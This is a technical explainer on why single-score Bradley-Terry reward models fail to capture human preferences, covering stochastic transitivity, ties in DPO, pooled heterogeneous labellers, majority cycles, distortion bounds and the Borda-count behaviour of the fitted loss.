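A well-known example shows why strong stochastic transitivity often fails. According to He and Natenzon, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave it in 1958, and Luce and Suppes later credited it to the statistician L. J. Savage. In Savage's version, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. In 1972 Tversky retold the story with trips to Paris, Paris with a small cash bonus, and Rome. Someone who is evenly split between Paris and Rome will always take Paris with the bonus over Paris without it. Strong stochastic transitivity then implies that this person will always take Paris with the bonus over Rome, even though a few dollars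 are unlikely to settle the choice between the two cities.

Tversky's own model of choice, *elimination by aspects*, avoids this conclusion. The chooser picks a feature at random, with a probability that depends on its importance, eliminates the options that lack it, and repeats this until one option is left. Features that two options share don't affect the choice between them. In the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, Paris and Rome each have features worth 1,000, and the bonus is worth 1. The two Paris trips differ only in the bonus, so the one with the bonus is always chosen. Against Rome, it is chosen with probability 1,001/2,001, barely more than one half.

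Language models often produce two nearly identical responses and a third in a different style. Suppose A is an explanation in a flowing paragraph with one misspelt name, A+ is the same paragraph with the name corrected, and B is an equally good explanation in bullet points. Labellers might choose A+ over A 95% of the time, because the spelling is the only difference. They might split evenly between A and B, because which format they prefer depends on the prompt and their mood. They might then choose A+ over B 55% of the time.

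In a model with one score per response, the even split means that A and B have the same score. A+ is then as far above A as it is above B, so any function of the score difference must give the two comparisons the same probability. The labellers' choices give 0.95 and 0.55, so no scores and increasing function can reproduce both, even though everyone can agree that A+ is the best of the three.

Experiments have found this pattern even where a single number measures quality. In 1969 Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. According to He and Natenzon, two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other.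 Area ranks the rectangles correctly, but it can't predict how often people choose each one, because that also depends on how easy the shapes are to compare.

When two gambles are similar in one attribute, the difference in the other can look larger. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment with a 29% chance of $3 (A), a 5% chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9% chance of $9.70 (C). Participants chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time, but A over C only 51% of the time. B and C have similar chances of winning, so the gap between their prizes stands out. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. They preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

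*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls strong stochastic transitivity a very demanding condition that many experiments have refuted. In three older studies that Rieskamp and colleagues cite, between a quarter and nearly half of all triples violated the condition.

### The right scores with a different curve

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparison that also gives each item one score. In its simplest form, the labeller's impression of a response is its score plus normally distributed noise, which is independent across responses and has the same variance for each. The labeller chooses the response with the higher sum. The preference probability is then Φ(r_A − r_B), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and the unit of score is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel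 distribution, the same procedure gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in Thurstone's model. A beats B with probability 0.841, B beats C with probability 0.841, and A beats C with probability 0.977. The first two probabilities each correspond to odds of 5.30, so the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C with odds of 28.1, or a probability of 0.966. The cycle sum is −0.42.

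Both models rank the responses the same way, and the discrepancy of just over one percentage point is hard to detect. With 100 labels per pair, the cycle sum would have a standard error of about 0.77, and putting the sum two standard errors from zero would take about 1,300 labels per pair. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two fitted models are "usually very similar". A developer who had evidence for the normal curve could replace the logistic function in the loss with Φ and keep the rest of the reward model.

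The curves differ more when one response is far better than the other. For a gap of four units, Thurstone's model predicts that the weaker response wins about 3 times in 100,000. A Bradley-Terry model that matches it at a gap of one unit predicts 126 wins in 100,000. Most datasets contain too few comparisons of this kind to show which is right.

### Why one number per response is not enough

In the Bradley-Terry model, each unit of score difference adds 1 to the log-odds, whichever responses the labeller compares. All three kinds of failure violate this rule. In Thurstone's model, the first unit of difference adds 1.67 to the log-odds and the second adds 2.09. The amount added depends only on the size of the difference, so using a different curve to convert score differences into probabilities corrects for it.

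Correcting the spelling in A to produce A+ raises the log-odds of being preferred by 2.94 against A, which is nearly identical, but by only 0.20 against B, the list. How much we can learn about quality from a comparison depends on how similar the two responses are. Similarity is a property of the pair, so a single score for each response can't represent it.

He and Natenzon study a family of models that add this information. The probability of choosing A over B is an increasing function of

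(r_A − r_B) / d(A, B)

where d(A, B) is a distance between the two responses. A large distance makes the responses harder to compare and pulls the probability towards one half. With the logistic function, a distance of 1 between A+ and A and about 15 between either of them and B reproduces all three probabilities in the spelling example. Thurstone's general model belongs to the family, with the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions as the distance. When two responses are nearly identical, a passing mood or a misreading affects the impression of both in much the same way, so most of the noise cancels and even a small improvement shows.

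He and Natenzon prove that for any finite set of options, a model of this kind exists exactly when the preferences satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. The rectangles, the frogs and Savage's bicycles meet this condition, but the labeller who looks at accuracy 80% of the time does not. That labeller chooses A over C with probability 0.8, which is lower than the 0.9 for both A over B and B over C. These models can't represent cycles either, because dividing a score difference by a positive distance can't change its sign. When different pairs draw attention to different attributes, the comparison can change which response wins as well as by how much. A model then has to represent several aspects of each response and how the labeller uses them in each comparison, rather than just a score and a distance.

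### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, so a labeller who sees no difference between two responses cannot report a tie. Christiano and colleagues split ties evenly between the two responses, but other developers discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Llama 3 developers, who left out pairs of similar responses when training with DPO. Discarding ties throws away labellers' judgments, which indicate that the two scores in each pair should be close.

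Statisticians extended the model to ties long ago. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold α. A wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B − α), B wins with probability σ(r_B − r_A − α), and the rest are ties. In 1970 Roger Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

p(A over B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + 2ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2) )

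where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The resulting probabilities are:

| Score difference | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |

The choice between them matters if a developer discards the ties. In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are exp(r_A − r_B), so the remaining choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With ν equal to 1, counting each tie as half a win also gives an exact fit, but halves all score differences. In the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties leaves a small inconsistency. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds among the untied choices are 1.47 for each adjacent pair and 2.80 for the highest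 against the lowest, which gives a cycle sum of 0.14.

To use either model in DPO, Chen and colleagues replace the score difference with the difference in implicit reward. The loss for a clear pair is the negative log-probability of the observed win, and the loss for a tied pair is the negative log-probability of a tie. Training then pushes the implicit rewards of a clear pair apart and pulls those of a tied pair together. Standard DPO cannot pull the rewards of a tied pair together. If a dataset labels one of two equally good responses as the winner, each gradient step on that pair makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

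Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO worsened results on both tasks. The tie-aware versions of DPO did about as well with the tied pairs as standard DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference policy.

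They also learned to recognise ties. On new translation pairs, a model trained by standard DPO on clear pairs alone correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both, identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. However, the ties in these experiments came from an automatic measure or from another DPO model's estimates, and people might judge different pairs to be equally good.

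Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the same threshold idea with α set to 0.5. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, of which between 0% and 30% were ties according to GPT-4's quality scores. On MT Bench, a set of conversational questions that another language model grades out of ten, the results were:

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
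|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but its largest lead on Mistral came with no ties in the data. Much of the benefit there must come from the threshold, which makes training push clear pairs further apart. The dataset size was fixed, so each tie replaced a clear pair, and on Mistral both methods got worse as ties were added. A second experiment, on conversations that people had labelled, gives better evidence for using ties. Training with 17% ties instead of none raised TODO's accuracy on held-out preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

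Both tie models still give each response one score, and the probability of a tie depends only on the score difference. The preferences of Savage's child would not fit these models either. The two bicycles are almost equally good, so their scores should be close and the models would predict frequent ties, but the child always picks the one with the bell. Between the bicycle and the pony, the child might well declare a tie. A labeller can declare a tie because two responses are equally good or because they are too different to compare, and the score difference can't distinguish these two reasons.

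## What happens when different people's preferences are pooled

Developers usually collect labels from many people and fit one set of scores to all of them. The labels reflect *pooled preferences*, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses A over B, which is the average of the individual probabilities. Even if each person's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled preferences usually don't.

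Suppose half the labellers score responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half are indifferent between all three.

| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pooled probability | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

Bradley-Terry scores can exist only if the log-odds of A over C are 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, a probability of 0.833. The actual log-odds are 1.05, so the cycle sum is 0.55 and no scores fit.

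### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Averaging the two halves' log-odds instead of their probabilities would have given 1, 1 and 2, which fit scores of 1, 0 and −1. This works for any population, because each person's log-odds sum to zero around every loop, and so do their averages. The average score is therefore a valid score for the whole group. But a label records only a choice, so the share of people who choose A estimates the average probability. To average log-odds, a developer would need to estimate each person's log-odds, which takes many labels from the same person on the same pair.

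The two averages differ because the logistic curve flattens. For the first half, widening the gap from 2 to 4 doubles the log-odds but raises the probability only from 0.881 to 0.982. The second half's probability stays at 0.5, so the pooled probability can never exceed 0.75 (log-odds of 1.10), however far apart the first half places two responses.

In this example a different curve would fit, as with Thurstone's model, because the pooled probability still rises steadily with the first half's score difference. The same is true whenever people agree on the scores up to a multiplying factor and differ only in how consistently they choose. If they value different things, changing the curve may not be enough. Suppose the labeller who looked at accuracy 80% of the time, and at clarity and brevity 10% each, is replaced by three groups in the same proportions, each of which almost always chooses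 by one of these attributes. The pooled probabilities are again about 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which no increasing function of a score difference can match.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several. One of their examples also shows that pooled preferences can mislead even when scores do fit. Three equally common types of reader score summaries by length:

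| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but the pooled choices slightly favor them. Types 1 and 3 each choose medium over short 73% of the time, and type 2 does so 5% of the time, which gives a pooled probability of 0.503. Medium is chosen over long with the same probability, and long and short are chosen equally often. The cycle sum is therefore zero, and the Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce the pooled preferences rank medium first. Type 2 prefers short to medium three times as strongly as the others prefer medium to short, but the curve flattens as the score difference grows, so this extra strength has little effect on the choices.

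### Majority cycles

The most severe failure, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described in the 1780s, is that voters with consistent preferences can form a group whose preferences are cyclic. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The labeller who picked one of three attributes at random had the same cycle.

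People who choose with some randomness can produce the same pattern. Suppose three equal groups score A, B and C at (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2). Each response has an average score of zero, so averaging the groups' log-odds gives a three-way tie. But two groups favour A over B by 2 and the third favours B by 4, so the average probability of A over B is (0.881 + 0.881 + 0.018)/3, or 0.593. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the pooled probabilities form a cycle whose log-odds sum to 1.13.

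In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask when any reward model could respect majority preferences. They require only that the response preferred by a majority gets the higher score, whatever the size of the majority. If no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. No scores can follow a cycle, as the example of the labeller with three attributes showed. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order meet the requirement.

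They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough. In a cycle A, B, C, D, either C beats A, so A, B, C is a cycle, or A beats C, so A, C, D is a cycle. Longer cycles can be reduced to cycles of three by repeating this step.

This condition is much weaker than requiring a cycle sum of zero. The pooled probabilities of 0.690, 0.690 and 0.741 in the first example satisfy it because the majority ranking is clearly A, B, C. When Liu and colleagues write that a reward model can represent preferences that have no cycles, they mean it can get the order right, though it may still get every probability wrong.

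### How likely cycles are

With three responses, cycles are uncommon. Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. Their main theorems concern a panel of m people who each rank the same n responses. If m is at least 3, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

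If three people rank three responses completely at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. Of these, 12 produce a majority cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. When n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18) to the power n/3. This is an upper bound on the chance that there is no cycle among all n responses, and with 300 responses it is 0.3%. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which nearly five are cyclic on average.

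The theorem concerns a growing number of responses, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can make a cycle more or less likely. When people rank three responses completely at random, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three people to about 8.8% in a very large group. Under the other model that Liu and colleagues study, the chance can fall to zero as the group grows.

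That other model is the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A person builds a ranking by picking a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Equal weights give completely random rankings. When the weights are unequal, the theorem requires them all to lie between two fixed bounds, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of people.

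Under the Luce model, the probability that a random person ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is Zermelo's formula, so the population fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel doesn't mirror the population. If the weights are all different and a developer keeps adding people to the panel while the responses stay the same, the panel's majorities eventually match the order of the weights and the cycles disappear. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model can't satisfy every majority of a fixed panel over a very large set of responses, but not that scores can't represent the population's preferences.

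Real annotators also differ from the ones in the theorems. Two people with random rankings would agree on half of all pairs, whereas the InstructGPT contractors agreed on 73%. Unequal weights can allow for that level of agreement, but they are bounded, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than another. This is more plausible when the responses are many samples from one good model than when they include obvious failures.

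A more serious difference is that both models treat how someone ranks A and B as independent of how they rank C and D, whereas actual tastes carry over from one pair to the next. A reader who likes brevity, for example, will tend to favour the shorter response in both pairs. Such regularities can remove cycles altogether. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie along a line, such as length, and each person likes them less the further they are from a personal ideal, an odd number of people never produces a majority cycle. This guarantee does not hold when tastes vary along several dimensions. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study as evidence that cycles occur in real populations, but their theorems don't establish how often labellers of language-model responses produce them.

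### Why pairwise labels can't reveal the groups

A natural remedy would be to find the groups and fit separate scores to each. If each person gives one anonymous label, this is impossible, because very different populations produce the same table of pooled probabilities. Consider three populations:

- Everyone is indifferent between A, B and C.
- Half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
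- Half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

In all three, every pairwise probability is exactly one half. No number of labels would distinguish them.

Rankings of all three responses would distinguish the three populations. In the first, each response comes in the middle a third of the time. In the second, B always does, and in the third, C always does. A ranking contains several judgments by the same person, so it shows which preferences go together. For three responses, the shares of the six possible rankings give five independent numbers, while pairwise labels give three.

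In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with the general result that pairwise preferences do not identify the types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. This need for rankings applies when labels are not linked by annotator. Two pairwise labels known to come from the same person also carry some information about that person's type. For example, in the second population, anyone who chooses A over B will also choose B over C.

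Even rankings may not be enough to distinguish indifference from disagreement. If all six rankings of three responses are equally common, the population could consist of indifferent people who rank at random or of six groups with firm, conflicting views. Telling these apart takes repeated judgments from the same people. Developers also lose information when they split rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores which pairs came from the same person.

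### Aiming for the average score

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everybody should maximise the average of the types' scores, because choices determine each type's scores only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one type's scores shifts every response's average equally, so the order of the responses does not change. Other ways of combining scores, such as judging each response by its least satisfied type, can give a different order after such a shift, although nobody's preferences have changed. Only weighted sums avoid this, and weighting each person equally gives the average.

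Anonymous labels are not enough to determine which response has the highest average score, even with two responses and two types of people. In one population, everyone prefers A to B by 0.2 on the log-odds scale. In another, three quarters prefer A by 1 and one quarter prefer B by 5. In both, a random person chooses A 55% of the time. But A's average score is higher by 0.2 in the first population, and B's is higher by 0.5 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any continuous curve relating scores to choices.

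A Pew Research Center survey shows how ranking responses by average score can differ from ranking them by average win rate, which is how a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks them under even sampling. The survey asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. One study used the survey's answers to estimate the scores that Republicans, Democrats and people without a party preference gave each possible answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score, but "Not too likely" had the highest average win rate, although it was only the second or third preference of each group.

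Knowing a little about the annotators helps. If every label comes with a second one from the same person, a developer can estimate how much score differences vary between people. Writing Δ for a person's score difference between two responses, Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled probability by

σ(average Δ) + ½ σ″(average Δ) × variance of Δ

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO in effect uses only the first term. In the opening example, the first term predicts 0.731 for A over B and 0.881 for A over C. The correction brings these down to 0.686 and 0.721, close to the true pooled values of 0.690 and 0.741. The scores being fitted are then much closer to the average scores.

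If someone of every type labels each pair, the average score difference can be recovered exactly, but only from the pairs on which all types agree. The odds that everyone picks A rather than that everyone picks C are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' score differences. In the opening example, both halves choose A with probability 0.491 and both choose C with probability 0.009. The log-odds are 4, and dividing by the two types gives the correct average difference of 2. Unanimity becomes rare as the number of types grows, however, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the other pairs and still reach the right answer. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

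### What pooling can cost in average welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a measure from voting theory to study how much worse off people might be when the average score can't be learned from anonymous labels. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k sets how sharply choices follow utility. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst population and with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people could get half of what was possible.

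If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many responses. For large k this is about k/2. RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion of at most D squared, and for large k at least about k. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

| k | Probability of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Lower limit for any method (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
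|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from a population in which each response beats every other half the time. For k = 5, let 2.5% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all others, while everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. The few people with strong preferences exactly balance the many with weak ones, so a method can only guess which response is special from the labels. But the special response has an average utility of 0.0247, against 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.53. This again happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a utility difference 100 times as large moves a choice probability only about 40 times as far from one half.

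Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the limit approaches 1 as k approaches zero. Noisy choices therefore help if there are enough of them, because when people almost always pick the option they prefer, their choices no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

Adding a KL constraint can make RLHF far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with responses a, b and c in which a tiny minority wants only b, while the majority values c at 1, a at 1/k and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both rarely do, but the minority's votes are enough to raise b's score above a's. This ranking would not matter if the policy could produce c, but if the reference policy almost never does, the constraint leaves only a and b, and RLHF selects b. The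 distortion grows exponentially with k. If the data pair responses in a correlated way, the distortion is unbounded even for a fixed k. Nash learning, which doesn't use scores, achieves the best possible value D in all these settings.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that people compared and the distribution that the reference policy produces. It studies RLHF with bounded scores. For a representative range of penalty strengths, RLHF's distortion is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to k times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is proportional to k, the best possible up to a constant. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses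 by collecting comparisons on responses from the reference policy.

These bounds describe the worst case for average welfare and don't predict typical results. At k = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility, but results fall to that limit only when the population is balanced so that every vote is an exact tie. The loss in that case is also small in absolute terms, about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation also assumes that a utility of 0.5 is worth the same for everyone, which can't be confirmed from people's choices.

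Part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. If half of users have utility 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other half the reverse, any fixed mix of A and B yields an average of 0.5, while a policy that uses each user's group can reach 1. Brodkey and colleagues give a method that matches the limit D within every known group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information, and both figures are far below the worst cases in the theory.

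### When fitted scores follow the majority

Voting theorists also object that RLHF can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two. But across all comparisons, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, and the fitted scores rank the colours by these totals, with red first.

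In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that developers rarely collect data like this and usually save money by having only one person label each pair. Xiao and colleagues assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, though different people may label different pairs, and prove that the fitted scores then respect majorities. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

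The proof rests on counting wins. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so responses with more wins get higher scores. With one label per pair, a response that beats all n − 1 others has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2. (Strictly, no finite score fits a response that never loses, but training keeps pushing its score up.)

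However, when only one person labels each pair, the "majority" in this theorem is that person's choice. Suppose a developer draws one of the five people at random for each pair of colours. Red always beats green, because everyone ranks it higher. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and red wins both with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. Blue therefore comes first less often than red, even though most people prefer blue.

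Generalisation weakens the result further. Suppose a reward model is trained on thousands of similar prompts, each labelled by one person. If it represents the responses to these prompts similarly, it can't fit each prompt's labels separately. It averages over the labels, much as if many people had labelled the same pair, and ranks red first again.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to cost constraints. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair first, then fitting the scores to the winners. Blue then has two wins, red one and green none, which matches the majority's preferences. But the vote discards the size of each majority, and so loses the little information that pooled labels contain about strength of preference. In the population where three quarters prefer A by 1 and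 one quarter prefer B by 5, this method turns a 55% majority into a certain win for A, even though A has the lower average score.

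## What minimising the loss returns when no scores fit

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss returns a set of scores whether or not the preferences are representable. If they are not, it returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true probabilities, weighting each pair by how often labellers compare it. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate. This ranking can put a response first even though a majority prefers another, and the order can change when labellers with the same preferences compare a different mix of pairs.

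The results below assume unlimited labels, preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and comparisons that link all the responses. Under these assumptions, the scores that minimise the loss are finite and unique up to adding the same constant to every score.

### The nearest representable preferences

Suppose labellers choose A over B with probability p, and the fitted scores predict probability q. The loss is −log q when A wins and −log(1 − q) when B wins, so its average over many labels is

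−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This average splits into two parts:

[ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ] + [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first bracket is the *entropy* of the label. It depends only on how evenly labellers split, and this much loss remains even when predicting p exactly. The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the predicted choice, here with only two outcomes. RLHF uses the same measure to compare a policy with its reference policy. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For example, if p is 0.7 and equal scores predict 0.5, the average loss of 0.693 consists of an entropy of 0.611 and a divergence of 0.082.

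Pukdee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole dataset:

L(r) = constant + the sum over pairs of w(A, B) × KL( p(A over B), q(A over B) )

Here w(A, B) is the share of comparisons that pair A with B, and the constant is the average entropy. The sum is the *excess loss*, the amount by which the fitted model's loss exceeds the loss of a predictor that outputs the true preference probabilities. The scores affect only the excess loss, so minimising the loss means minimising the weighted average divergence.

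If the preferences are representable, some scores make every divergence zero, and training recovers the exact probability for every pair that labellers compare. Otherwise, training finds the representable preferences that minimise this weighted average. Pairs that labellers never compare have zero weight, so predictions for them depend entirely on scores learned from other comparisons.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. It is 0.144 when the predicted probability is 0.99 and the true probability is 0.90, and 0.071 when the two are swapped.

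### Predicted wins equal observed wins

The scores at the minimum satisfy a simple set of equations. If A's score rises by a tiny amount, the average loss on the pair A, B changes at the rate q(A over B) − p(A over B). The loss falls if the model predicts too few wins for A and rises if it predicts too many. At the minimum, these effects must cancel over all of A's opponents:

the sum over B of w(A, B) × q(A over B) = the sum over B of w(A, B) × p(A over B)

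The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts A will win, and the right side is the share that A actually wins. The same equation holds for every response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the loss is a convex function of the scores, so any scores that satisfy all the equations minimise it.

Zermelo's original method for computing the scores uses these equations directly. It starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly applies

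new strength = old strength × actual wins / predicted wins

The process raises the strength of any response that wins more often than predicted, and the strengths stop changing when each response's actual and predicted wins are equal. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) calls this the standard method for calculating Bradley-Terry rankings. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), it reaches the unique solution from any positive starting point if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, and the likelihood of the data never falls at any step. The method can be slow, but Fang and colleagues describe variants that converge much faster.

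The equations constrain only each response's total number of wins, so a model can predict too few wins for A against B and too many against C, as long as the two errors cancel.

A neural network can't adjust each score separately, so the number of wins it predicts for a response may not match the number in the data. If only a linear last layer is trained, the predictions instead match the data on the average difference between winners and losers in each feature the layer uses. For example, if one feature is length, the derivative of the loss with respect to its weight is zero when winners are longer than losers by the same average amount in the predictions as in the data. The model therefore reproduces labellers' overall tendency to choose longer responses, even if it is wrong about which pairs show it.

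### Ranking by average win rate

The *average win rate* of a response is how often labellers prefer it to another response drawn at random from a given distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against a response drawn uniformly at random.

The proof uses only the win-matching equations. Suppose A has a higher fitted score than B. Then the model predicts that A does better than B against every other response and wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so A's predicted total is higher. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so A's actual total is higher too. By the same argument, equal scores mean equal totals, so ranking responses by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by actual total.

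*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that the step from scores to predicted win rates works for any strictly increasing curve. The match between predicted and actual wins is specific to the logistic function. With Thurstone's normal curve, the corresponding equations weight comparisons differently depending on the predicted probability, so the win totals may differ. Some developers also penalise large scores. The win totals then no longer match exactly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still follows average win rate.

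The average win rate is also called the *Borda score*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a related voting rule in the 18th century. Under Borda's rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. They conclude that training on the Bradley-Terry loss combines these contexts by Borda's rule, although nobody chose it.

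If each person always picks the response they value more, a response's average win rate is its average percentile in people's personal rankings. This percentile depends on how many responses a person values less, but not on how much less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still rank responses by their average value if each person's value for a response is a shared value plus random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. This condition fails if people agree about some responses and are sharply divided about others.

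### A cycle produces equal scores

Suppose labellers choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. If they compare all pairs equally often, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one opponent and one third with the other, or half overall. Equal scores predict this overall win rate exactly, so they minimise the loss.

The model then predicts an even split for every pair, with a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.637, so the excess loss is about 0.057 per compared pair. Training would return the same equal scores and the same loss if labellers were indifferent between all three responses, so the trained model can't be used to tell a strong cycle from indifference.

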